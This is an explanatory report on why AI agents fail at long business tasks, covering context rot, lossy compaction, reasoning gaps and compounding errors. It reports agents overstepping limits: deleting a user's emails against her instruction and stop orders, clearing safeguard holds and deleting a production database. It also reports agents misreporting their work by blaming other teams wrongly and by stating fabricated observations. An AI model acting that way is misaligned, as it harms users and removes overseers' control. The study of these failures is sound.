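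In one failed run, an agent searched a shop's catalogue for products that met certain criteria, but stopped after finding none in the first 100 of more than 200. In another, an agent read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46. In a third, an agent changed a spreadsheet's column names despite being instructed not to. An agent could break a finance manager's rule in the same way without any compaction, while the rule was still in its window.

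These results probably overstate context rot, because some of the decline comes from the extra work in a larger task. A catalogue of 200 products takes more work than one of 20, and even a person with a perfect memory would make more mistakes on it.

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four open models answer hard questions by searching the web or a fixed collection of documents, with context windows of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. In short runs, the models' wrong answers tended to be confident. As runs grew longer, the models more often gave up, or gave a wrong answer while stating in their reasoning that they hadn't verified it. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about obscure facts, 58% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of those two ways. Its average run there used about 67,000 tokens, a third of its window. Telling the model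 to keep searching barely changed the rate.

Hard questions produce long runs, which could explain this pattern without any context rot. But the same failures turned up on questions the model answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts. In a more direct test, reported in an earlier version of the paper, Xia and colleagues kept only the latest three rounds of work at each step. Giving up and unverified wrong answers almost disappeared, although many more runs never finished. So the accumulated record seems to be part of the cause, especially when it is full of failed searches.

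An accountant might not mind if an agent gives up on an invoice, since somebody can take over. An unverified answer is worse, because the finance team receives it without the doubt recorded in the agent's trajectory.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, attributes agents' loss of accuracy on long tasks to the number of steps rather than the length of the record. Nine models, including the fairly old GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, did synthetic jobs such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. Accuracy fell faster as operations accumulated when Mittal shortened the record. It fell about as fast when the model received all the operations in one message as when they came one at a time. These results are a good reason not to cut the record carelessly, but they are weaker evidence that length does no harm, because the shortened records also lacked some of the agent's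 own earlier working, which it needed.

### How far the problem has shrunk

The best models have become much better at finding a passage in a long input. In a common test, MRCR v2, eight nearly identical requests are hidden in a long conversation, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them. The other seven replies can distract the model, much like the similar codes that made Liu's small models fail.

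In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% on this test at 128,000 tokens but only 26.3% at a million, according to R&D World. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* reports 76% at a million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and 18.5% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% on inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey from March. In September, OpenAI reported 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra at the same lengths. Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

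For this kind of lookup, Astra's effective limit is now nearly as high as its hard limit. Combining many parts of a long input is more difficult. In GraphWalks, the input is filled with a network's connections, and the model must trace routes through them. *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos* (Buntz, 2026) gives April scores of 80 for Claude Mythos Preview and 45.4 for GPT-5.5, though Buntz calls the comparison a soft one.

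Neither test has an agent choosing its own searches and following rules for hours. OpenAI says Astra is better at keeping earlier constraints in force when a user adds new requests, but gives no figure. A near-perfect MRCR score means the invoice agent can probably find the finance manager's sentence if asked about it, but the score doesn't measure whether the agent will apply the sentence unprompted on the fortieth invoice.

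### Shortening the record

Most harnesses manage the record instead of letting it grow until it no longer fits. Every method of doing so can lose something.

**Truncation** deletes the oldest text, which in an agent's record often includes the user's request. A milder version deletes only old tool results and leaves a marker in their place. When Xia and colleagues kept only the latest three rounds of results, GLM-4.7's accuracy on one set of questions rose from 66% to 80%. The model also made nearly twice as many tool calls, partly to recover information that the harness had deleted. Deleting purchase orders this way would do the invoice agent little harm, because it can fetch them again.

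**Compaction** replaces the record with a summary, usually written by the same model. In Xia and colleagues' tests on BrowseComp, it cut GLM-4.7's rate of giving up or offering unverified wrong answers from 58% to 1.4% and raised its accuracy from 34% to 49%. But 42% of the runs with compaction ended without an answer, mostly because the agent was still searching when it reached the 100-round limit.

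On long coding and research tasks, Salle and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse on one benchmark when compaction came early. Salle and colleagues think compaction does less harm on such tasks than on most, because the agent's work is saved in files that it can reread afterward.

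A summary can also change the information it keeps. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to send a friend the film titles the friend had requested. The summary changed this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title in the user's note, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. The same analysis found that the summary changed the task's meaning in 15 runs and invented something for the agent to deliver in 5.

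**Retrieval** keeps material outside the window and brings in only what a search finds. The invoice agent does this when it looks up purchase order 7731. The weakness is that something has to prompt the search. Salle and colleagues saved a complete copy of the record to a file before each compaction and told the agent where it was. Scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the benchmark where early compaction had already lowered its score. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) suggests that a backup may go unused because an agent that doesn't know what is missing has little reason to look for it.

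A model can also write a short program that reads the tool results and returns only the part the model needs. In Zeng and colleagues' tests at 128,000 tokens, this raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 39% to 49% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 11% to 24%. But the program may extract the invoice number and amount and skip the line in the email saying the supplier has changed banks.

**Written notes** are important details that the agent records in a file as it works. In the same tests, they raised GPT-5.2's score from 39% to 44% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 21% to 31%, but DeepSeek-V3.2's fell from 11% to 8%. Notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time. OpenAI's newer arrangement for Codex adds retrieval, so Astra keeps notes from one window to the next and can also search the earlier windows for anything missing from the notes.

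What the harness carries forward between calls can greatly affect an agent's performance. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a test in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's harness, which preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. OpenAI's harness changed two settings, so some of the gain may not come from memory.

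**Sub-agents** each do part of the task in a separate window and return a short result. Xia and colleagues compared seven methods on two models. Sub-agents worked best for the stronger model, Qwen3.5, raising its accuracy on BrowseComp from 35% to 54%, but had the lowest average of the seven for GLM-4.7. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 27% inside Anthropic's own agent framework, which encourages sub-agents, and 34% without it. In some runs it sent out sub-agents without the tools they needed, had to start again itself, and made up details. Information can be lost in both directions, since the main agent may not pass on the finance manager's rule and sees only what the sub-agent reports.

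### A rule that disappears in a summary

The finance manager tells the invoice agent that payments to suppliers with new bank details must wait for her approval. On the 12th invoice, the bank account doesn't match the one on file, so the agent holds the payment. During the 32nd invoice, the record reaches 380,000 tokens, and the harness prompts the model to summarize it. The model writes: "Processing supplier invoices from the inbox. 31 done: 30 payments scheduled, 1 on hold. Continue with the remaining emails and send a note for each."

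The summary is accurate and gives the agent enough to carry on. It mentions the payment on hold but no longer gives the reason. On the fortieth invoice, another account doesn't match. The supplier's email explains that the company has changed banks, so the agent updates the vendor list and schedules the payment.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such rules side constraints. Removing one changes which actions are acceptable but not the task itself, which makes the rule easy to drop. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, whereas a rule matters only for continuing correctly. Their summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but the models still dropped many.

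In one of their benchmarks, an agent has to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one rule on average, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary drew on the one before it, so a rule that dropped out rarely had a way back. The models differed a lot: GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7 of the three rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.5. (The lost rules didn't start the cheating in these runs, which began before the first compaction.)

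Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary kept 81% of the instructions. It lost only 6% of those about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An instruction like "Do not pay without approval" falls into the two groups that were lost most often.

Wang and colleagues report that summaries kept a far lower share of the rules, just 17% on average. They mostly used smaller open models and placed each rule at the start of a long record, often one stitched together from separate conversations. The 81% figure is the better guide to a good commercial coding agent, though its users' rules were presumably about code, not payments. Marking a rule as important or repeating it makes it somewhat more likely to survive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rules also survived more often when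 they came late in the record or the record was short.

Wang and colleagues tested how losing a rule affects an agent's behaviour. In 100 sessions, they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and agents deleted emails in 30 sessions.

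Whether an agent deleted anything depended heavily on whether the summary kept the rule. Deletions occurred in 2 of the 25 sessions whose summaries kept it (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summaries left it out (37%). Some agents may have read "continue" as permission, which could account for some of the deletions, but every agent got such a message, so that alone wouldn't explain the difference.

### The deleted inbox

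Wang and colleagues modelled their experiment on a real incident. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". In posts that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue writes that this had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. A screenshot shows it running commands to delete old emails despite her repeated orders to stop, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

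The incident is well documented, but there is less evidence for its cause. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue, and the public posts don't include the summary that would confirm it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her reply when someone suggested that the agent had other instructions to be proactive. She said she had deleted all the ones she could find, but might have missed something and hadn't figured that part out. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on when she later told it to stop.

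Accounts differ even on the extent of the damage. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but according to the database entry, it attempted to delete emails. Yue's explanation is plausible, especially since Wang and colleagues produced the same failure with the summary prompt they associate with the incident. The incident was probably a case of a rule lost in compaction.

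### Keeping the rule out of the summary

A rule is safer in text that the harness never summarises. In Salle and colleagues' set-up, each new window began with the system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness supplies), followed by the summary, so a rule in the system prompt would have survived every compaction. The finance manager's nine o'clock message could be lost in compaction because it exists only in the conversation.

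Wang and colleagues automated the transfer with a small model that read each user message and copied any lasting rule to a separate list, which the harness attached to every summary. The list kept 90–95% of the rules. When a model then had to choose between an action that broke a rule and one that didn't, it chose the permitted action 93–96% of the time, compared with about 54% after ordinary compaction.

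The method reads only what users write, so a supplier cannot add a rule by email. However, a rule the finance manager forwards to the supplier inbox would also never reach the list.

Having the rule in its context doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the email experiment and restated the rule right after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. For payments, a company would want the accounting software itself to refuse a new bank account until the finance manager has approved it.

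## Reasoning gaps: wrong steps from the right information

The agents that deleted emails even after Wang and colleagues restated the user's rule had a reasoning gap, because they had the information they needed and still took the wrong step.

Testing for a reasoning gap starts with finding the step that went wrong and the fact that should have prevented the error. If that fact was true, in the agent's records and in the text the model read at that step, the error is a reasoning gap.

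Suppose the company pays for its forty chairs twice. It has already paid invoice 2291-A when the supplier sends the same bill again as 2291-B, and the agent schedules another $4,800. That could happen in several ways:

- The search for past invoices times out, and the agent writes that it found no duplicate. This is a hallucination, because no search result supports the claim.
- The search finds 2291-A, but compaction drops the result before the agent schedules the payment. The fact is no longer in view, so the limited context is to blame.
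- The search finds 2291-A, and the paid invoice is still in view, but the agent treats 2291-B as a separate purchase because its last letter differs. This is a reasoning gap.

The company loses the same $4,800 each time, but each failure needs a different fix. Comparing the agent's claims with its tool results exposes the invented search, and a better summary would have kept the lost result. Neither fix helps with the reasoning gap, where the record is complete and the agent may quote it correctly.

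Sometimes the agent never had the fact it needed. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes actions that look proper but break company policy because the agent can't see the deciding facts. If a colleague paid for the chairs by company card, and the agent's tools don't show card payments, better reasoning would not have stopped the second payment.

Skipping the duplicate search counts as a reasoning gap because the agent has the instruction to search, even though it doesn't have the result. Context rot is harder to distinguish from a reasoning gap, because in both cases the text is in the context window. One test is to rerun the step with only the two invoices and the rule. If the model then gets it right, the length or clutter of the record was probably the cause.

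### Kinds of reasoning gap in business work

A common error is to apply a rule without its exception. Suppose a company pays every invoice that matches its purchase order, unless the warehouse has reported damage. The agent reads the damage report, finds that the invoice matches, and pays anyway. Agents have also issued wrong refunds and charges in τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test.

*RuleTrek* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 11 models apply rules to facts scattered across many files. In one setting, each agent received a complete, human-checked set of the relevant rules, including exceptions and the order in which rules override one another. GPT-6.1-Sol did best, scoring 60%, but it scored only 43% on procurement. When it also had to find the rules in the original documents, its procurement score fell to 27%. The number of rules doesn't explain the low procurement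 scores, since the tax tasks involved more rules in longer chains and the same model scored 86% on them.

A model can detect a departure from policy and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules and identified 11 of the 13 known departures from policy. In one of the two misses, it detected the departure but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the problem.

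Agents also settle conflicts between records arbitrarily. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between sources, such as a contract that says 14 days and a vendor list that says 30, from conflicts over time, where somebody has revised a record. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the simulated records of an invented company. In one question, a customer received three renewal offers and signed one. Each offer's price had an expiry date, and only one offer was still valid on the day of signing. Only one of the agents' 84 attempts at two such questions was correct. Some of the failures may have been due to poor searching, because an agent that never opened the offers wouldn't have seen the dates.

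An agent's plan can also reach the goal but omit a requirement. *CXBench* (2026) tests customer-service agents in regulated industries on both the result and the required process. In banking, seven models reached the right outcome in 94% of runs but also followed the process in only 6%. In insurance, agents often failed to read the policy summary before checking whether the person reporting a claim was authorized to do so. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the grader. Across all the industries, 466 runs had the right outcome but failed on process, and in 329 of them only another language model, acting as judge, marked a failure.

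Agents may remove an obstacle that they should have reported. If the accounting software refuses an invoice because the supplier is on hold, the agent can clear the hold and carry on, treating a safeguard as a fault. A coding agent at the software company PocketOS made a similar mistake when it deleted a production database, which did more damage than the original problem. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026), a test of personal-assistant agents, included a vague request to clean up a software project where broad deletion would destroy unfinished work. Across its safety cases, unsafe actions often came from agents doing too much in pursuit of a legitimate task.

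Failing to ask the user a necessary question also meets the test for a reasoning gap. The agent doesn't have the fact it needs, but it does have a sign that something is missing, such as an empty receipt search or an instruction with two readings, and it wrongly goes ahead without asking.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026) gave agents requests from simulated users who left some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked for clarification in 23% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The questions were often poor. Of the 609 questions that all models asked across all tasks, 24% were about something the user had left out, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

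*AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal raises an agent's success rate by about 15 percentage points but does little to reduce violations of constraints. It also found that how often agents asked questions varied about twice as much between harnesses (the software around the model) as between models. A company may therefore be able to get the same model to ask more questions by changing its harness.

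Finally, an agent's explanation may not match what it did. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that coordinated a sales case and left it pending. In its filing note, the agent blamed several other functions, including marketing, for not issuing their records. It had sent four messages, none of them to marketing. Marketing's record was missing, but the agent gave the wrong reason. An accountant who reads "warehouse did not supply a receipt" will call the warehouse, when the error was that nobody asked for the receipt.

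### Research problems and office problems

These failures are surprising given what the same generation of models can do. AI agents have solved major open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several more as wrong, but the physicists rechecked those problems and found the errors in their own solutions.

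A model that can do this can clearly reason through many dependent steps. The difference is largely in what the task supplies. Each physics problem had a definite answer that a program could check, and the experts who wrote it had already decided what to calculate. Chandra and colleagues describe most of the work as extending known methods to a new case, but stress that someone must first choose a worthwhile question and turn it into a calculation. They add that, in their experience, current agents are poor at switching to a related, easier problem when the original is too hard, though they say they cannot quantify this.

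The one problem that Astra missed fits the pattern. The task was to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the solution depended on reading some of the terms loosely. No agent solved it. Two other prompts turned out not to specify a convention, and the graders accepted the different choices the agents had made. An accounts department can't accept different readings when a contract leaves the payment date unclear.

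Gruenbaum and colleagues made a closer comparison by testing the same models on the same invented company with and without the rules stated. With the rules stated, the models had to answer questions such as what percentage of customers in each size class have an urgent support ticket open. When the agents could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 such questions correctly.

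The other questions depended on a fact that no question or document stated. One asked what service credit a customer was owed. The contract record listed 0%, but on a recorded call the account manager had promised a credit of five percentage points for each calendar month of the contract in which the customer had to open an urgent ticket. The credit was capped at 15% and would start from the first such month. The customer had opened urgent tickets in four months, which would make 20%, so the cap applied. The right answer was a 15% credit for the ten months from December 2023 to the end of the contract.

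On eight questions of this type, with three attempts at each, the best agent was right 18 times out of 24. Four of the six models were right at most 6 times. One of those four, Claude Sonnet 5, had tied for first place when the rules were stated. So a high score on well-specified questions is a poor guide to how well a model will do when it has to discover that the obvious record is wrong.

Gruenbaum and colleagues designed all eight questions so that the obvious record would mislead, and they used one company's data. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often the obvious record misleads in ordinary business questions. The low procurement scores in *RuleTrek* also show that giving an agent all the rules isn't always enough, because it still has to work out which facts, in which files, make each rule apply.

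### Which features of a task explain failure

Long and colleagues studied what makes a task hard for an agent. They built 134 tasks on working copies of services such as email, calendars and shops, and ran 17 models three times on each. They labelled the tasks with features that might cause trouble, such as needing several services at once or leaving part of the goal unstated.

For the strongest models, including GPT-5.5, these features accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks, while the subject area, such as email or shopping, accounted for 9.6%. For the weakest models the two shares were about equal, which suggests that these models still struggled with some kinds of software. More than 70% of the variation among the strongest models remained unexplained.

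| Feature of the task | Average change in score, in points |
|---|---|
| Needs several services at once | −11.6 |
| Leaves part of the goal unstated | −17.4 |
| Conditions change during the task | −17.0 |
| Agent must confirm the result after such a change | −20.6 |

Fewer tasks had the last two features, so those figures are less certain. Unstated goals are the most worrying for a reviewer because they barely changed how agents worked, whereas tasks that spanned several services made agents take visibly more steps. Long and colleagues call this a silent failure, in which the agent carries out a plausible plan aimed at the wrong result. An invoice agent might process every bill correctly in the order it arrived, when the finance manager wanted the ones with early-payment discounts done first.

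Some models failed in the opposite way. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 sometimes gathered the evidence and identified the right action, but stopped before sending the email or submitting the form. This counts against them on the benchmark, though a company might prefer that an agent stop before making a $4,800 payment.

*Claw-Anything* (May 2026) tested agents in a messier environment. Its 200 tasks gave agents access to months of a simulated user's activity, with an average of ten services per task and about 190,000 words of records. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, completed 34.5% of tasks on a single attempt and 20% on all three attempts. Success rates fell as the designers added more contradictions between services.

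In one comparison, agents completed 25.9% of tasks when the user asked for something, but only 6.7% when they had to look through the user's activity and offer useful help unprompted. Without a request, the agent must first decide what the problem is.

The most frequent failure in *Claw-Anything* was that agents found the relevant records but didn't take the right action based on them. Hallucinations were comparatively rare, so an agent with a low hallucination rate can still be unreliable. Both benchmarks tested models that predate GPT-6 Astra, so their percentages shouldn't be read as current error rates.

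### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Puzzles were central to an earlier argument about whether models can reason at all. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Giving the models the solution method didn't help, and near the point of failure they reasoned for less time, although they had room to continue.

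Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the test was at fault. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and models often cut the long list short. When asked instead for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one correctly, though Lawsen ran few trials. Shojaee and colleagues had also included river-crossing puzzles with no solution and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

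Later work supported parts of both sides. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve river crossings with 100 pairs of travellers once the tests used only solvable puzzles. The model still failed the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when it had to give only a few moves at a time. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), a model made each move with a tool call and saw the result, but its performance still collapsed.

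These models are all old now, so the dispute is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The finding that models do better when they write a program than when they work through every step themselves has held up better. On the business questions with stated rules, Gruenbaum and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra answered 8 of 27 correctly when it had to read and count the records itself, and 24 when it could run code. An invoice agent should likewise use a program for addition.

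### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Other people would have less to check if agents could reliably catch their own reasoning errors. However, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried.

Later results on self-correction are more favourable. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' written reasoning and found that a range of open models often repaired them before finishing the answer. A planted error may be easier to spot than one the model produced itself, since the model had no tendency to make it. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports gains with and without outside resources, but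 the gains were steadier with them. Developers have also begun to train models to correct themselves. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) lists two such methods, SCoRe and S²R, which reward a model for successful checks and corrections.

Outside feedback can make a model look better at correcting its own errors than it is. If the accounting software rejects a payment with the message "order 7731 already paid", and the agent then cancels it, the software found the error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) distinguishes correction with outside feedback from unaided correction, and finds that the success of unaided correction depends on the task. An agent that mistakes a duplicate invoice for a new one may get no outside feedback, because the bank will accept the second payment too.

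An agent that reasons for longer doesn't necessarily correct its mistakes. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined how open models solve interactive CAPTCHAs, the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When a model formed a wrong belief about a puzzle, it usually did so early. It later questioned the belief at least once in 89.4% of attempts but gave it up in only 7.5%, so an agent that expresses doubt about a belief hasn't necessarily corrected it. Models also reported fabricated observations in 58% of the attempts with the least reasoning and 85% of those with the most. Harder puzzles probably require more reasoning, so length itself may not be the cause.

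Stronger models will not necessarily be better at correcting the errors they still make, either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) summarises a study by Li, which found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. The stronger models made fewer errors, but their remaining errors were deeper. A company using a stronger model would therefore make fewer wrong payments, but a second check by the same model would catch a smaller share of them.

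### A lasting limit or a shrinking one

The gap is shrinking for rules and facts that somebody has written down. When agents in *RuleTrek* had to find the rules as well as apply them, GPT-5.5 scored 45% and the newer GPT-6.1-Sol scored 55%. Google's small models improved from 27% with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 46% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Training on the right kind of work can also bring quick gains. In *Claw-Anything*, training a fairly small open model on 1,500 successful runs raised its success rate from 9.8% to 33.5%, nearly level with GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may not carry over to a real office, because the same process generated the training and test tasks.

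These gaps don't look like a fixed limit on reasoning, and the physics results make such a limit less plausible. But progress is uneven. In the same setting, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 24 points higher than GPT-5.5 on tax but only 5 points higher on procurement.

Unstated goals are different because reasoning can't reliably recover them. If the finance manager has never told anyone that she wants to hear about repeat orders from a new supplier, a new employee would struggle as much as an agent to infer it from the purchase orders. At best, the agent can notice that it doesn't know and ask. Astra's 23% rate of asking suggests that models are improving from a low base. An agent that asked about all sixty invoices would miss nothing the manager cared about, but it would leave her with most of the work. *LHAW* (2026) argues that agents need to judge when an answer is worth the interruption, and that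 they still lack a dependable way to do so.

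## How errors add up over many steps

People often estimate an agent's chance of finishing a task by multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds. If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, and the steps don't affect one another, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish the twelve-step invoice task 89% of the time, a seventy-step task 49% of the time and a hundred-step task 37% of the time.

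In *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, written for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Reeve and Behrens give the example of a five-step customer-service job. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, the whole job succeeds only 33% of the time.

The same formula gives the number of steps an agent can take before its chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). That chance falls to 50% after about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and about 693 steps at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step allows a task ten times as long with the same chance of success.

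The measured success rate depends on what counts as one task. If an agent processes 60 invoices at 12 steps each, with a 99% chance of getting each step right, about 53 invoices would come out right. This is the more useful figure if each invoice has its own session, because a mistake in one then doesn't affect the others. The chance of completing all 720 steps without a mistake is under 0.1%.

### What the formula leaves out

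Some steps are harder than others. Opening an email almost never fails, but matching an invoice that bundles three orders may often fail. Suppose eleven of the twelve steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 90% of the time. The whole task again succeeds 89% of the time, but a company could now remove most of the failures by checking one step.

Some errors do no harm, and agents repair others. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs in which agents had made errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they repaired every error and in 21% of those where they repaired none. They did no better when they repaired only some, completing 18% of those runs. Agents probably repair more on easy tasks, so the repairs may not explain the whole difference. Still, the results show that an error is not always fatal, contrary to the assumption behind pⁿ.

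How many errors an agent recovers from depends on the model and the harness. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small model Qwen3-8B later fixed only about 19% of its wrong steps on long tool-using tasks. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) tested whether the way a harness reports an error affects what the agent does next. When only the tool's own message reported a temporary fault, five of six small and medium-sized open models retried the call in at most 37% of cases, although a retry might well have worked.

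*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) replaces pⁿ with a model in which a run can be clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. In its example, each step of a clean run has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each step of a contaminated run has a 5% chance of turning that error into failure. If the agent never repairs errors, the run has about an 11% chance of surviving 100 steps. If the agent has a 50% chance of repairing the error at each step, that chance rises to about 77%, even though the agent makes new errors at the same rate.

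### Errors that make further errors likelier

Because an agent's mistakes stay in its record, they may lead to new ones. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to a set of common words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

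Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a steady error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' histories so that a chosen share of the past answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their explanation is that a run of wrong answers makes another wrong answer a more likely continuation. Very large models were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one, so increasing model size solved the problem of length but didn't remove the effect of past errors.

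Reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. With reasoning switched on, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reasoning also let models do more in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432.

An agent on a real task can't ignore its earlier results so easily, because it needs them. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This estimate is loose because they looked for agents that kept repeating a mistake, and the repetition could have other causes.

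Later findings are mixed. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' accuracy on the same problems with and without earlier wrong answers in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, success on a problem without earlier wrong answers barely predicted success after two of them (a correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so it tended to succeed on the same problems in both cases. Repairing an error may even help later, since *When to Intervene?* found that agents that had recovered from one error recovered more easily from another of the same type.

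Reasoning models have a different weakness on long tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, chains of small calculations in which each used the previous result. The model got the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. In a follow-up experiment, most of the gap came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added just 144 tokens. So p itself can fall as n grows, and a company that measures accuracy on short tasks may overestimate it for long ones.

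### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent can work unattended.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. This is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps. Each agent then has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and its chance of success falls to 25% at twice that length. On this model, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Mittal's synthetic jobs give this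 some support, since a constant rate fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the rest, accuracy followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a certain length, so a test just short of that length would not have revealed the coming drop.

METR's own figures show a wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons than a constant failure rate would predict. In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a METR report from May 2026 put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. With a constant failure rate, the 80% horizon would be nearly four hours.

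These estimates are rough. The range for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 61 hours, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its test suite at the time couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The figures also predate GPT-6 Astra, so today's horizons are probably much longer. METR published an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that gains remained rapid, but results were weaker where the work needed judgment.

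In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve had fitted the data better:

chance of success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

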